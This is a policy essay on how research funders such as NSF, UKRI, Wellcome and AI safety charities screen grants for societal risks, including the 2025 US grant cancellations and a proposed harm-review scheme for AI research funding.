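In 2022 Congress told the National Science Foundation (NSF) to consider societal risks when it awards grants. Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act, now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, gave the agency two years to revise its instructions so that applicants could describe any "readily foreseeable or quantifiable risks to society" and ways to reduce them, or state that no such risks were apparent. NSF's director would evaluate the answers, with input from peer reviewers, and consider them in funding decisions "as deemed necessary". NSF could therefore refuse to fund research because of its societal risks, but Congress set no standard for doing so.

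NSF missed the August 9, 2024 deadline for revising the instructions and asked the public for advice later that month. Its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* contained seven questions, including how to change merit review and what problems that might cause. The Stanford HAI team that runs the Ethics and Society Review proposed that applicants also describe possible harms in the "broader impacts" statement they already write about their project's benefits to society. The team thought adding one or two people to existing panels might take less time than setting up a separate process.

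Comments closed in December 2024, and NSF later archived the request. No new instructions appear to have followed. NSF's *Implementation of policy changes to proposal and award policies and procedures guide* (2026) postponed the next edition of the agency's guide for applicants because the White House was having the federal grant rules rewritten. But NSF said it would keep issuing separate notices, including ones to carry out statutes, so the postponement doesn't explain why it has not acted on section 10343.

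NSF asks applicants how their research will benefit society, but apparently still has no general rule requiring them to describe how it might do harm. Robert Schwartz criticized IRBs for the same imbalance in 1983.

### British funders and AI safety charities

British funders of biology have asked about misuse for more than a decade. In *Managing risks of research misuse* (2015), two public research councils (the BBSRC and MRC) and a large medical charity (the Wellcome Trust) announced that they would not fund a project with a serious risk of misuse that nobody could resolve. They expected such cases to be "extremely rare". They admitted that the danger could be very hard to spot in an application, so they required researchers to report new risks as the work went on.

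UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that includes both councils, now has its own *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, last updated in June 2026. Peer reviewers and funding committees raise concerns, and UKRI can ask for more expert advice or make a grant depend on a safety committee's review. UKRI promises that declaring a risk "will not prejudice funding decisions" if the researchers have suitable safeguards. This is sensible, because applicants who expect to lose funding for mentioning a risk have a reason to leave it out. UKRI has not said what share of proposals raise concerns or how many it has refused.

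The policy covers AI only when it is applied to biology, as in software that helps design a pathogen. But the 2015 funders thought their principles would suit other fields, and at least one of UKRI's principles suits AI well. It says researchers must consider safer methods first, such as using a harmless substitute to study how a virus enters cells. AI researchers can follow the same principle by testing a risky training method on a small model first.

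AI funders should help pay for the precautions they require. Wellcome's *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy* requires precautions and offers funding for some of them, including safety training and staff to manage biological risks. A small university group may be unable to afford an isolated computer network or someone to monitor its AI agents, so requiring these without funding them could have the same effect as refusing the grant.

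Charities that fund AI safety also worry that safety research can make models more capable. For example, safety researchers helped develop the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which made ChatGPT a much better product.

The clearest published rule on what counts as safety research comes from NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a program it ran with Open Philanthropy and a related foundation, Good Ventures. The funders excluded proposals that would increase safety mainly by improving ordinary performance, such as making a medical program more accurate. They did not exclude projects that worked directly on safety and also advanced capabilities. They planned to spend $20 million over two years, and Open Philanthropy gave $5 million.

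The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among people and AI systems, comes close to such a rule for a different reason. Its *Research Grants 2025* (2025) told applicants that the foundation was unlikely to fund work aimed at commercially valuable results, because others would pay for it. The rule is meant to make good use of the foundation's money, but it probably also screens out some research that would make models more capable.

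Neither charity's published rules contain a direct question about capabilities. The charities could ask every applicant what new abilities a model would have if the project succeeded, and who would be likely to use them first.

| Funder | Who reviews | Share of proposals affected | Can it refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Two ethics experts, with a fuller assessment for serious cases | 57% raised some ethics issue; 10% of signed projects had conditions | Yes, after a second assessment |
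| NSF under section 10343 | The director, with peer reviewers' input | Apparently none so far | Yes, at the director's discretion |
| UKRI | Peer reviewers and funding committees | Not published | Yes, if safeguards are inadequate |
| NSF and Open Philanthropy program | Reviewers using NSF's criteria and the program's own | Rule covered all applicants; number excluded not published | Yes, if the work was out of scope |
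| Cooperative AI Foundation | Internal and external reviewers | Rule covers all applicants; number excluded not published | Yes |

### Grants that the US government canceled

A funder that judges societal effects may end up judging politics. In April 2025 NSF began canceling grants that no longer fit its priorities, and within weeks it had ended more than a thousand, many of them on diversity or misinformation. NSF explained that it would not support research on combating misinformation if someone could use that research to restrict Americans' freedom of speech. It was therefore judging the research by its societal effects, since it considered what other people might do with the findings.

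NIH canceled hundreds of grants on subjects such as gender identity. In a standard letter, it told researchers that no change to the project could make it fit the agency's priorities. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that many of these cancellations were illegal and that NIH had not given reasoned explanations for them. In August the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let the cancellations stand temporarily, because claims over the money probably belonged in another court. It left in place the ruling against the internal guidance that led to the cancellations.

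That month President Trump also signed Executive Order 14332, which requires senior political appointees to review new grants and treats peer reviewers' recommendations as advisory. It bars agencies from using grants to promote "anti-American values", a phrase it does not define. This order led NSF to postpone its guide for applicants in January 2026.

These decisions partly resemble ethics review, since in both a funder considers what the work may do to society as well as the quality of the science. But the European and Stanford reviewers assess a project before it starts, tell the researchers their concerns and usually let them fix the problems. In 2025 officials canceled work already under way, often using the same wording for many projects, and NIH ruled out any fix. The suspension of tuberculosis grants under the 2025 order on gain-of-function research is closer to ethics review, because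 officials gave a safety reason for it.

Refusing to review societal effects would not have protected the researchers whose grants were cancelled, so the cancellations don't show that funders should avoid asking about consequences. NSF had not put section 10343 into practice, and NIH didn't need an ethics panel to cancel grants on gender identity. Officials relied mainly on their power to end grants that no longer served the agency's priorities. However, a vague ethics rule would give officials a more respectable reason to cancel the same grants, and section 10343 lets NSF's director decide how much societal risks should count.

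European science officials worry about interference too. In November 2025 the European Research Council's president, Maria Leptin, warned that academic freedom was under growing pressure, including within Europe. According to the council's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), she had told the European Parliament in February 2025 that the council's credibility depended on its autonomy in judging proposals. The council scores proposals only on scientific excellence, and ethics experts review the successful ones separately. This separation prevents an ethics expert who dislikes a project from quietly lowering its scientific score.

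Donors can have conflicts of interest. Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Good Ventures, was an early investor in Anthropic. There is no sign that this affected the program with NSF, which barred employees of both charities from taking part in proposals. But an investor in one AI company could benefit from a rule about which research is too dangerous to fund, so a charity should disclose such investments and keep the people who hold them out of decisions about those rules.

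### Conditions for many grants and a veto for a few

Every applicant for AI research money should answer a short question about possible harms. They should be free to write that they see none, as section 10343 allows, since that will often be true. The funder could have experts check a random sample of those answers.

An advisory panel should then look at projects that would release a model, tool or dataset for others to use, or test one on the public. It should read only proposals already chosen on scientific merit. In the programs that Buljan and colleagues studied, about 8 to 15 percent of proposals succeeded, so waiting until scientific review is over would spare the panel at least 85 percent of the reading.

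Grant size matters here because review costs money. If one review takes $2,000 worth of people's time, it costs 13 percent of a $15,000 grant but only 0.25 percent of an $800,000 grant. The proposals that Stanford's panel had reviewed by late 2024 averaged roughly $420,000, so the same review would cost about half a percent of that. For very small grants, the written answer is usually enough.

Whether a funder can veto a project should depend on the kind of work, not its size, because a student with a few thousand dollars can strip the safeguards from a model with downloadable weights and publish the result. The funder should use much the same short list of work as an AI company's reviewers. University teams rarely train the largest models, so the funder should pay most attention to what they plan to publish and to any test in which an agent could attack real computers.

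The type of applicant should affect the conditions of funding more than the decision to fund. A university team without secure computers could get money for them or do the work somewhere that has them. A company could submit its own internal review, if it lets the funder read the reasons for its conclusions. Neither should be exempt because it is well known. If only one experiment is too dangerous, the funder can pay for the rest of the project, as NIH did with a proposal it had referred for review in 2019.

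Funders, like companies, should not veto research over disputed social questions. Research on misinformation may look like a defense of democracy to one administration and like censorship to the next. The European criteria for AI are too broad because an expert who dislikes automation could treat any effect on the labor market as serious. A panel can reasonably ask a team how it will limit the harm to workers, but it should not refuse the grant because it wants fewer jobs automated.

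Funders should follow the same rules on deadlines, written reasons and appeals as companies should for their internal reviews. Researchers also need some protection once they have hired people and begun work. A funder should be able to end a grant early if the team breaks a condition or can't contain a new danger, but not because a new director has different priorities. Private charities and government agencies can both write this limit into their contracts, though a later administration may try to get out of an agency's commitment.

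Funders should probably tell one another when they refuse one of the few projects on the veto list. Otherwise, a team could take the same dangerous experiment from one funder to the next until one missed the problem. Funders should keep other concerns to themselves, so that a researcher whose project one panel disliked can still get a fair review from another.
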